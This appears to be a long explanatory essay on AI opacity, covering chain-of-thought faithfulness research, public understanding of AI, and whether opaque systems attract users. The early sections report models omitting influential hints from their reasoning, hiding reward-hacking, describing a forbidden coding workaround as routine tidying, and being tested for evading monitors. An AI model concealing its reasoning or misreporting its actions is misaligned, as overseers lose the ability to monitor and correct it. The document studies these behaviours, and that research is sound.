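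Researchers can test whether a model relied on its written reasoning in a given case by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study that shortened, reworded or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. If a model gives the same answer after losing the second half of its reasoning, the second half was probably not needed. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using that step. *Lie to Me* concludes from this work that faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process behind the answer, varies with the task and with how the reasoning is laid out, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

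### Planting a hint

Tampering with a model's written reasoning can show that the written steps affected its answer, but not whether something unwritten did too. To test for unwritten influences, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint very likely changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

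Some of the answers would have switched to the hinted option without the hint. Suppose that out of 100 four-option questions, 40 answers switch to the hinted option and 5 switch to each of the two remaining options. Then about 5 of the 40 switches are probably due to chance, and the hint caused about 35. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, its faithfulness score is 10 out of 35, or 29%, rather than 10 out of 40.

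*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models mention the hints that influence their answers. It used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Both models mentioned the hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that omitted the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not simply leaving it out to save space.

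In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to take the hint more than 99% of the time. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

Those models date from early 2025, so their scores may not apply to current ones. Even then, models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* cites another study that found the same for three reasoning models, though that study used only hints about what the user believed.

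### What a missing hint means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose the professor's remark makes the model look harder at option C, and the model then writes out a chemical argument that settles the question. The reasoning leaves out how the model came to consider C, but its steps still produced the answer. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning a sham. But a reader who wants to know what would have changed the answer still doesn't learn about the professor's remark, on which the answer depended.

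The scores also depend on the researchers' choices. For example, they must decide whether a model has mentioned the hint if it notes the professor's view in its first line and then argues entirely from chemistry. The position of the hint also matters, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). A single percentage for a model therefore means little without the details of the test.

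Another worry is that planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by using ordinary questions. One test is to ask a question and its reverse. If a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument was probably produced to justify an answer already settled by something else, perhaps a leaning towards "yes". The paper found that models which reason at length were generally more faithful, though not entirely.

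### GPT-6 Astra writes less of its reasoning down

Companies now often ask whether someone reading a chain of thought could tell what the model is doing, a property they call monitorability. This differs slightly from faithfulness, because reasoning can be accurate as far as it goes and still omit what a reader needs to know. Lindsey gave the decline in monitorability as one reason for the change of priorities at Anthropic.

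OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed measurements on a recent model. Astra performs a task, and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. In hint tests, the monitor has to say whether a planted change influenced Astra's answer. In other tests, it has to say which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

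OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 60% and clears 90% scores 0.54. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra writing shorter reasoning, which often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and more often writing little or no reasoning. In several tests, the gap largely closed for longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

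In a test of health questions called "Patient Opinion", a planted change (judging by the name, the patient's own view) shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like independent grounds for them. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly wrote that it was getting round the rule. OpenAI doesn't take Astra's milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

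In the same health test, however, Astra acknowledged the planted change in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This result is the most relevant to the woman with the sore back, because users read final answers. Companies often keep the full chain of thought to themselves, and even Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for OpenAI, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Earlier work tended to find that models disclosed more in their chain of thought than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a divergence between the two in open-weight models. The two texts can evidently differ in either direction, so one is a poor guide to the other.

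OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) plays down the decline somewhat by describing the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning tests that push the model to evade its monitors. But the system card reports the decline under ordinary conditions too. The adversarial tests also address what Astra could hide if it tried, which matters more to OpenAI than to someone asking about painkillers.

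### Hard tasks leave more of a trail

Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. If a problem needs twenty intermediate results and the model can hold only a few of them internally, it has to write out the rest, and a reader can follow them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, made this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR repeated the hint experiments with hints that the models could use only after working something out, and the models nearly always wrote out that work. A hint such as "the professor says C" requires no such work, so it can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

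OpenAI reports that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. But some tasks that earlier models had to work through in writing may no longer require written reasoning. With it switched off, Astra can do far more than earlier models could. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold.

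A current model can probably answer in one step an easy question such as whether someone may take ibuprofen with lisinopril. For everyday questions like this, the model's stated reasoning is least likely to be what produced the answer. By contrast, an engineer who watches a model repair a large program for six hours may learn a good deal from its notes.

### People misreport their reasons too

People's accounts of their own reasoning can also leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have played a part, almost everyone denied it.

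Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases explain their choice with a plausible theory of why anyone would make it, rather than by observing what caused it. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only heard the situation described guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is similar, since "I carried the one" is what most people would guess about anyone who had done that sum.

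People describe their reasoning more accurately when they have deliberately followed a procedure, such as long division on paper, and something similar is true of models. A human expert's stated reasons therefore also deserve some doubt as an account of how she reached her conclusion. But a model's explanation is easier to test, because anyone can open a new chat and ask the same question with one thing changed, while nobody can return a shopper to the same moment with the stockings in a different order.

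### What a user can do with a stated reason

A stated reason is useful as an argument. The woman can check her tablets' leaflet or ask a pharmacist whether ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril. If it does, she has good grounds for avoiding ibuprofen, wherever the chatbot got the idea. She loses those grounds if the reason is false, although the advice could still be right. Carrying the one likewise proves that 36 + 59 is 95, though the model seems not to have used that method.

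The same reason is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, and so of what it will do next. Someone who believed that the model carries the 1 would expect mistakes only in sums that need carrying. But the method in the graph could also go wrong on 31 + 62, which needs no carrying, if the rough estimate was too far out. Similarly, the woman might conclude that the chatbot checks every painkiller against her blood-pressure tablets, and stop mentioning the tablets.

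She can test that by deleting lisinopril from her message and asking again in several new chats. If the answer is paracetamol every time, lisinopril made no difference to the recommendation, however prominent it was in the explanation. If she also wrote that she would rather not take ibuprofen, she can remove that sentence and see whether the advice changes. She needs to repeat each test a few times, because a single changed answer may be chance. This is a small version of the researchers' hint test. The main limitation of both is that they can only detect influences that somebody thought to vary.

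## Whether people who know less about AI are more willing to use it

Most people have the wrong idea of how chatbots work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers them. They published the data, which Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?* Only 28% chose the right answer, that the chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply.

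Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database. When asked how the system was trained, 39% of people knew that it had learned from huge amounts of text, while a third thought programmers had written down rules for how to write. About half (51%) knew that AI can make things up. The figure was 52% among non-users and 49% among users, a gap too small to mean much in a survey of this size.

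A chatbot's model writes its answer one token at a time, but many chatbots can now search the web first, so the database theory isn't absurd. Mishra suspects that people who believe in the database trust chatbots more than they should. This is plausible, because they would expect a wrong answer only where an entry was wrong, but the analysis doesn't compare trust among people with different beliefs. Regular users believe in the database about as often as everyone else, so the belief can't explain who uses chatbots.

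### Feeling informed

People say they understand AI better than their test results suggest. In the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% of 5,154 American adults said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and averaged 48% correct, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing if everyone had to choose one or the other. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49% correct.

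Daily AI users know a little more of the vocabulary. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,000 Americans, 41% of daily users knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", compared with 34% of all respondents.

Self-ratings of AI knowledge can also be misleading. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do, such as translate correctly or deceive people. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to hold views like those of the lowest scorers. Both groups were among the most likely to support unrestricted development of advanced AI, with 46% of the self-rated experts and 39% of the lowest scorers in favor.

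Studies that rely on people's ratings of their own AI knowledge may get different results from studies that test it. The best-known research on AI knowledge and willingness to use AI relied on tests.

### Seven studies with the same direction

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, by Tully, Longoni and Appel (*Journal of Marketing*, 2025), reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In four small polls by the same researchers, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

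Study 1 compared 27 countries. The researchers measured AI literacy with an index of AI "talent", which combines the number of people in AI jobs with programming activity and coursework. They measured receptivity by averaging the shares of people in each country who agreed with four statements in a late 2021 Ipsos survey, for example that AI products make their life easier. Average agreement ranged from 37% to 80%. It was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score of another. Adjusting for the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, reduced this difference to about 4 points.

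This is weak evidence about individuals. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI, and most people who answered the Ipsos survey were not AI engineers. Also, one of the four statements was about trusting companies that use AI, which is different from wanting to use it.

The other six studies tested people directly. For some studies, the researchers wrote a 25-question test. For the others, they had Claude and ChatGPT write questions on 17 areas of AI knowledge and chose one question per area. The table's last column shows the change in receptivity, in scale points, associated with one more correct answer.

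| Study | Participants | Test | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for four assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 questions | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a person, 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
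| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | Agreement with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a person, 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7, "human" tasks | 1,006 members of a consumer panel, split between the two sets of tasks | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a person, 10 tasks (1–7) | −0.12 |
| 7, other tasks | | 17 questions | The same, for 10 different tasks | +0.08 |

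In Study 2, the students saw a one-page report written by ChatGPT, then said how they would use such a program for an opinion piece, a history report, a poem and a story. The scale ran from not using it, through using it for ideas or a first draft, to submitting its text unchanged. Students who knew more about AI might only have been warier of submitting unchecked text, so the researchers also compared students who would use the program in any way with those who wouldn't use it at all. Students who scored lower on AI knowledge were still more willing to use it.

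The link is small in all six of these studies. Among the studies that didn't split the tasks, it was strongest in Study 4, where a person who got five more questions right scored about half a point lower on the seven-point scale. Test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in receptivity in that study, about 8% in Study 3, and about 0.5% in Study 5. A link this small might be useful to a marketing department with a million customers, but it is little help in predicting whether one person who knows nothing about AI will want to use it.

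### From magic to awe to willingness

Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. Someone who sees a program judge whether a joke is funny may think it has a sense of humour, while a person who knows about pattern matching can see how it might do this without one. The program impresses the first person partly because, as with a conjuring trick, they can't see how it's done. The awe they feel makes them more willing to use AI.

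This part of the research bears most directly on opacity because, if it is right, some of an AI system's appeal comes from users not knowing how the system works.

In Study 4, participants rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" from 1 to 7. Ratings were on average 0.09 points lower for each extra correct answer on the literacy test. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between literacy and receptivity to AI passes through seeing AI as magical. They multiplied the change in magic rating per correct answer by the change in receptivity per point of magic, among people with the same test score. They estimated the product at between −0.03 and −0.01, roughly 10% to 30% of the total change in receptivity per correct answer, which was −0.10.

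Study 5 added questions about awe, such as whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps. People who scored lower on AI literacy again found AI more magical, and they also felt more awe. The indirect link from literacy through magic and then awe was between −0.05 and −0.02, which could account for all of the study's weak total link between literacy and willingness to use AI.

The multiplication assumes that seeing AI as magical makes people more receptive to it. It would give the same result if people who already liked AI were more inclined to call it magical, or if enthusiastic news coverage made people both more receptive to AI and more likely to see it as magical. In Study 5, the researchers measured magic, awe and receptivity by asking how far people agreed with statements, so a general habit of agreeing would also connect the answers.

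A supplementary study of 1,032 people came closer to testing the cause. The researchers described AI-written music to half of them as "enchanting and magical" and to the others as "practical and efficient", then asked how likely they would be to have AI write a birthday song for a friend. If people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them, the link should be stronger after the magical description. The correlation was −0.12 after that description and −0.06 after the other, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The result doesn't support the theory, but it doesn't refute it either, because one paragraph of description may be too little to change how magical AI seems.

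The researchers also didn't measure the first step, the belief that AI has human qualities. Other polling suggests that this belief is common but not universal. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a poll of 353 Americans from September 2025, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, and 47% said it doesn't. People who don't know how a system works also don't always find it mysterious. The 45% who think a chatbot looks up its answers, for example, have an explanation that is ordinary but wrong.

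### Less faith in AI, and more fear of it

Tully and colleagues found no sign that the link arises because people who know less about AI overestimate it. In Study 5, lower scorers rated AI as *less* capable of seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane. In a later check with 203 people and the 26 tasks from Study 6, low and high scorers didn't differ reliably in how capable they thought AI was. A similar check with 202 people found that lower scorers thought it somewhat less ethical to give those tasks to AI.

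People with lower AI literacy in Study 5 were also more afraid that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete or cut them off from one another. When the researchers adjusted for fear and perceived capability, the link between low literacy and receptivity grew stronger. In the terms used earlier, these people were more receptive to AI but did not trust it more, and may have trusted it less.

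The finding about fear depends on the test, however. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 79% of high scorers but only 48% of low scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop AI far beyond human ability. Some of this difference probably arises because people gained points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which gives those who know it more reason to worry. High scorers were also more likely to consider curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, by 91% to 68%.

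### When the link reverses

If the link exists because AI seems magical, it should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In Study 6, the link was indeed weaker for such tasks. But the 26 tasks differed in many other ways, so for Study 7 Tully and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ten matched pairs. The cooking pair was creating a fusion dish that represents a cultural heritage and scaling up a recipe for 4–6 people to feed 75–100. The health care pair was counselling people at the end of life and analysing medical test results.

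Each participant saw only one kind of task. People who knew less about AI were again keener to have AI do the tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but people who knew more were keener to have it do the others. Answering five more questions correctly was associated with a preference for AI about 0.6 points lower for the first kind of task and about 0.4 points higher for the second.

This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that knowing less about AI makes people more receptive to it. It fits the magic theory, but Study 7 didn't measure how magical AI seemed to people, and a simpler explanation also fits. People who know more about AI may have a better idea of what it is good at. At the time of these studies, it made more sense to trust AI with a large recipe than with a dying patient. The earlier checks on perceived capability don't rule this out, because they used each person's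 average rating across all the tasks, which doesn't show whether someone rated AI higher for some tasks than for others.

### What the tests counted as knowledge

The longer of the two tests covers general digital knowledge, including where not to store passwords, what an American health privacy law prohibits, and whether an algorithm is responsible for what a person types in a text to a friend. Neither test includes a question about how a chatbot chooses its words.

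Some of the answers scored as correct are also debatable. One question asks which statement best describes how AI systems are programmed. The correct answer was that computer code programs them, and anyone who chose data lost the point, though a language model gets most of its behaviour from data. On another question, people lost the point for saying that algorithmic decisions are complex code that nobody can explain, an answer an interpretability researcher might well choose.

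A more serious problem is that some questions overlap with the attitudes they are meant to predict. One question on the shorter test was where AI typically excels. "Pattern recognition" was correct, and "creativity" and "emotional understanding" were wrong. A person impressed by AI's creativity would lose a point and would probably also be happy for AI to design a fashion collection. Tully and colleagues partly address this by dividing each test into technical questions and questions about limitations and ethics. People who scored higher on either part tended to be less receptive to AI. The question about where AI excels was not in the technical part, so that question can't fully explain the result.

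### One study, five kinds of tool

Study 3 is the only one in which participants reported their past use of AI. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed its public data. Tully and colleagues had averaged each person's use of five kinds of tool: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website designers, and health apps for things like meditation and sleep. About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant in the previous six months. For each of the other four kinds, 65% to 78% had not used one in that time.

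The average falls as literacy rises, as the original paper reported, but most of the fall comes from the four less common tools. After adjustment for age, income, sex, general knowledge and desire for autonomy, a one-standard-deviation rise in literacy (about 2.3 correct answers) multiplied the odds of having used such a tool by 0.68. For a tool that 30% of people use, that would mean a drop to about 23%. For writing assistants, the multiplier was 0.94, which is not reliably different from 1.

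When Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same factors as the original paper, including readiness to adopt new technology, he found that people with higher AI literacy did use writing assistants less often. The link for chatbots may therefore be real, but it depends on which factors the analysis adjusts for. He thinks people who know less have *tried* more kinds of AI product, which is not the same as wanting to use AI more in general. He chose this breakdown after the data were public, so it needs confirming on new data. Still, the result for writing assistants is better evidence about chatbots than an average that includes meditation apps.

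### Careless answers

People who click at random would also produce a pattern in which lower knowledge goes with higher use. In Study 3, a random clicker would get about 4 of the 17 test questions right and report an average use of 3 on the five-point scale, compared with actual averages of 12.5 and about 1.8. By a rough calculation, 20 random clickers among the 401 participants would be enough to produce the reported slope, even if knowledge and use were unrelated in everyone else.

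People who click at random would also make the link look strongest for unusual tools. They would claim to have used any tool 80% of the time, since only one of the five answers is "Never". That rate is unremarkable for writing assistants but far above the true rate for a website design tool.

Twenty is realistic, given that 67 of the 1,171 people in Study 6, which recruited through the same service, either failed a check at the end or admitted to answering at random. Tully and colleagues removed those people and still found the link. Study 3 relied on a check at the beginning, but there the link remained after adjusting for scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature, which people answering at random would also fail. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all the results, though it may have inflated some of them. The data are public, so anyone could drop the lowest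 scorers from Study 3 and check whether the link remains.

Study 2 had the most obvious problem with inattentive students. A question near the end told them to choose "married" whatever their real marital status, and 41.9% got it wrong. Passing this check was also correlated with the literacy score. The researchers had planned to exclude students who failed but kept them in the main analysis, and they report that the result was statistically significant with or without them.

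### Knowledge that nobody assigned

In all seven studies, the researchers measured AI literacy but did not change it. People who know more about AI differ from others in many ways, and adjusting for a few of these differences doesn't account for the others. In Study 3, for example, AI literacy correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.51). Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether teaching people about AI would make them less receptive to it, and call for research on the question.

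The results are also getting old. Ipsos ran its survey a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the students in Study 2 judged a very early version of it. According to Rutgers, the share of American adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between November 2024 and August 2026. A chatbot's poem may have seemed magical to someone who had never seen one, but it probably seems less so to someone who sees them often. Tully and colleagues expected that better systems and changing norms might alter the link.

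### Studies that find the opposite

Other researchers have argued that knowing less about AI makes people less willing to use it. *Latent profiles of college students' AI literacy* argues that students who don't understand how AI works or what its risks are become uncertain and then distrustful, while those who understand it gain confidence in its output and want to use it.

In several recent studies, people with higher AI literacy were more willing to use AI or had more positive attitudes towards it. *AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy* reports a correlation of 0.38 between literacy and willingness to use AI among 221 nurses. This link is stronger than in any of Tully and colleagues' six studies of individuals, and it runs in the opposite direction. In *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, which covers 1,482 students, higher literacy was associated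 with more positive attitudes (a correlation of 0.29) and less anxiety (−0.43). *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* reports a similar pattern among trainee teachers.

In this kind of research, "literacy" often means how competent people feel rather than how much they know. *Turkish adaptation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale* describes a common scale on which people rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 7. One of them is "I can select the most appropriate artificial intelligence" for a given task. Total scores run from 12 to 84, and the averages of 58 for the nurses and 53 for the nursing students fit that range. If those studies used such a scale, their literacy scores are self-ratings.

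People who use AI more are bound to feel more competent with it. In the Rutgers survey, daily users were 23 percentage points more likely than the public to say they understood the basics, but scored only one point higher on the test. A researcher who had only the self-ratings would conclude that people who know more about AI use it more, while the test scores alone would suggest that knowledge makes almost no difference to whether people use it.

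Acceptance of AI can also depend on the kind of understanding people have. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people with a better understanding of AI ethics considered AI less acceptable, while those with greater general AI skills accepted its personal use with somewhat more confidence.

Surveys that compare people by education also conflict with the findings of Tully and colleagues. Schumann, writing for Rutgers University, reports that among nearly 4,800 Americans surveyed in late 2024, those with more education and higher incomes knew more about AI and were more likely to use and trust it. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 46% of Americans without a degree had used a chatbot, compared with 57% of college graduates and 65% of people with postgraduate degrees.

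Education is a poor stand-in for AI literacy, though, because it also affects the kind of work people do. In the Civiqs poll, 24% of people with postgraduate degrees had used chatbots mainly for work, compared with 9% of people without a degree. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI.

### Using, preferring and trusting

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure use of AI, others measure trust in it, and others measure whether people choose it over a human. Suppose the woman with the sore back uses a chatbot every day at the office, where her employer expects it. She thinks it is accurate about most things, but she would rather ask a pharmacist about her tablets. She would count as an enthusiast in a survey of use, as fairly positive in a survey of trust, and as unreceptive in Studies 4, 6 and 7, where people chose between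 AI and a human.

Many people use AI despite worrying about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, although views of AI are more negative than positive, even among younger adults. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let it make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

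Whether someone prefers AI to a person also depends on what they think of the person. Someone who has had bad experiences with doctors might choose AI without expecting much of it. This could partly explain why people who knew less about AI in these studies were more receptive to it even though they didn't rate it as more capable, but the researchers didn't ask what participants thought of the human alternative.

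The two sets of results mostly agree on trust. The better educated people in Schumann's account trusted AI more, and the people in Tully and colleagues' studies who knew more about AI thought it more ethical and, in one of two tests, more capable. The results conflict on willingness to use AI, where the outcome depends on the task and on how researchers measure knowledge. The evidence that people who know less are more willing to use AI is strongest for tasks that seem to need a human touch. It is weak for everyday use of chatbots, and for practical tasks such as scaling a recipe, the evidence suggests that people who know more are more willing.

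In slides from October 2025, Tully and colleagues warn that low AI literacy among managers and employees can lead to "uncritical adoption". Their studies don't show this, because nobody in them had to accept or reject an answer that might be wrong. Their AI literacy tests also didn't measure whether people could check what AI produces. A pharmacist who thinks chatbots look things up in a database would do badly on these tests, but she could still spot dangerous advice about ibuprofen that a software engineer with a perfect score might miss.

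## Whether hiding how a system works attracts people or puts them off

The studies of AI literacy can't show whether opacity itself attracts anyone, because they compared different people rather than different systems. In a direct test, researchers show comparable people more or less of a system's workings, or tell them more or less about it, and record what they do. Such tests have given opposite results. Employees at a fashion company followed a system more closely when they couldn't see how it worked, while members of the public became more willing to let an algorithm check their skin for cancer after someone explained the algorithm to them.

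### The guru effect

The best-known argument that obscurity attracts people is about writers rather than machines. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber asked why obscurity, a flaw in most authors, seems to help the reputation of some intellectuals. He argued that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

In Sperber's account, a reader trusts an author, perhaps because her teachers admire him, so she expects his writing to be worth the effort. When she can't follow a passage, her trust leads her to decide that it is beyond her, and so presumably deep, rather than confused. She works at the passage until she finds some meaning in it, which seems to confirm that the meaning was there all along. Her admiration then gives other people a reason to trust the author. Sperber thinks this can escalate across a whole population, with each reader relying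 on the others' admiration though few of them have understood the text.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer that a text is deep because it is hard to follow. Suppose 20 of a physicist's 100 paragraphs contain a deep idea, and lay readers are baffled by 80% of the deep paragraphs and 20% of the others. That makes 16 baffling paragraphs of each kind, so a baffling paragraph has an even chance of being deep, up from one in five. Now suppose another author also writes 20 deep paragraphs in 100, but baffles readers 90% of the time whether or not a paragraph is deep. Then 18 of the baffling paragraphs are deep and 72 are not. The chance that a baffling paragraph is deep is still one in five, so this author's obscurity is not evidence of depth. In both cases, the initial estimate of one in five also needs some support besides other people's admiration, such as predictions by the physicist that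 experiments confirmed.

The guru effect has to be adapted for chatbots, because their answers are usually easy to read and only the calculation behind them is obscure. In the AI version, a user would think that a machine whose workings nobody can follow must have noticed something that people miss. But a large language model is equally hard to follow when it is right and when it is wrong, so its opacity gives the user no reason to believe one answer over another. Opacity might be a weak reason to choose one system over another, since the most capable models tend to be large and hard to explain, but a record of each system's accuracy would be a much better guide.

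### Enchanted determinism

In the guru effect, the reader supplies the impression of depth herself. With AI, some of that impression may come from how other people present the technology. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) describes a way of talking about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, in which the systems have "superhuman" accuracy and insight but nobody can fully explain how they get their results. The systems are "enchanted" because they seem beyond explanation, and the "determinism" is the belief that they still reliably detect real patterns, including patterns in people's characters and emotions.

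When a company says that its system is accurate but that it can't explain how the system works, the two claims support each other. Customers might worry if they heard only that the company couldn't explain its system, but the claim of accuracy makes the mystery sound impressive. The mystery also makes the accuracy harder to dispute. Someone who loses a job offer because software scored her interview badly can't point to a faulty step if the company says the software detects patterns no human could.

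Campolo and Crawford are mainly concerned with who takes responsibility in such cases. So are Thomasen and Kellen (2025), whose *Smoke & Mirrors* describes claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. Guest and colleagues charge that talk of mystery helps to sell AI, but on Thomasen and Kellen's account, companies have a reason to encourage such talk even where it doesn't raise sales.

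Both papers analyse how people talk about AI but don't measure how that talk affects an audience. An advertisement could present a system as mysterious and brilliant and still put customers off.

### Sending handbags to shops

The strongest evidence that people follow an opaque system more readily comes from a field experiment at a large fashion company. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. The company was Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

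For half the decisions, the allocators got a recommendation from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they got one from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays.

Suppose a shop sold 2, 4 and then 12 of a handbag over the past three weeks, and the formula gives those weeks weights of 1, 2 and 3. The forecast is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 12 × 3) ÷ 6, or 7.7, so the formula recommends sending eight. An allocator who expected to send four can see that the 12 raised the forecast. She might decide that a wedding fair brought in unusual customers that week, and send four after all. If the machine-learning model also recommends eight, she has no calculation to examine in this way.

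The allocators accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the simple formula. When they used the formula, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money. Brown reports the direction of these effects but not their size. DeStefano and colleagues found the pattern in situations where the allocators felt very uncertain, and they describe the two models as performing similarly. If so, the results were probably worse with the formula because the allocators overruled its good recommendations.

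To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. They concluded that the allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". When the formula recommended something surprising, the allocators looked for the cause, made up a story connecting the sales figures to the recommendation, and overruled it. They believed they understood the process better than they did. On average, their changes made things worse, although a story like the one about the wedding fair can be true, in which case the allocator has information that the formula lacks.

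The interviews also produced a second explanation, which was that the allocators felt reassured because they knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. Sperber's readers also base their trust on other people, but these colleagues had tried the model, so their approval was some evidence of its quality. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the result to the two causes together: the allocators couldn't question the model, and they knew that people like themselves had worked on it.

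The experiment is weak evidence about opacity alone, because the two systems also differed in the data they used and in who had helped to build them. A cleaner test would give everyone the machine-learning model and show only half of them how it reached its recommendations. The allocators also hadn't chosen either system. They relied more on the opaque one, but they might still have picked the formula if asked which they wanted to keep.

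A company can also get its staff to follow recommendations without hiding anything. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who set clearance prices with the help of recommendation software. According to the business school IESE, most managers strayed from the software's prices more when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara later gave them clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, and those who had overruled the software most began to follow it more. The feedback clarified the results of their decisions but didn't explain how the software calculates a price. It may have helped because managers who can see how much revenue their changes lost have less reason to trust their own beliefs about those changes.

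Showing people how a model works doesn't always make them more critical of it. In a series of experiments summarised by the inclusive-design project We Count, it made them worse at spotting the model's large mistakes.

### Doctors seem easier to understand

The main evidence that opacity puts people off comes from studies of medical AI. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants and an advertising study. Longoni also contributed to evidence for the other side, in research by Tully and colleagues that attributes some of AI's appeal to its seeming magical.

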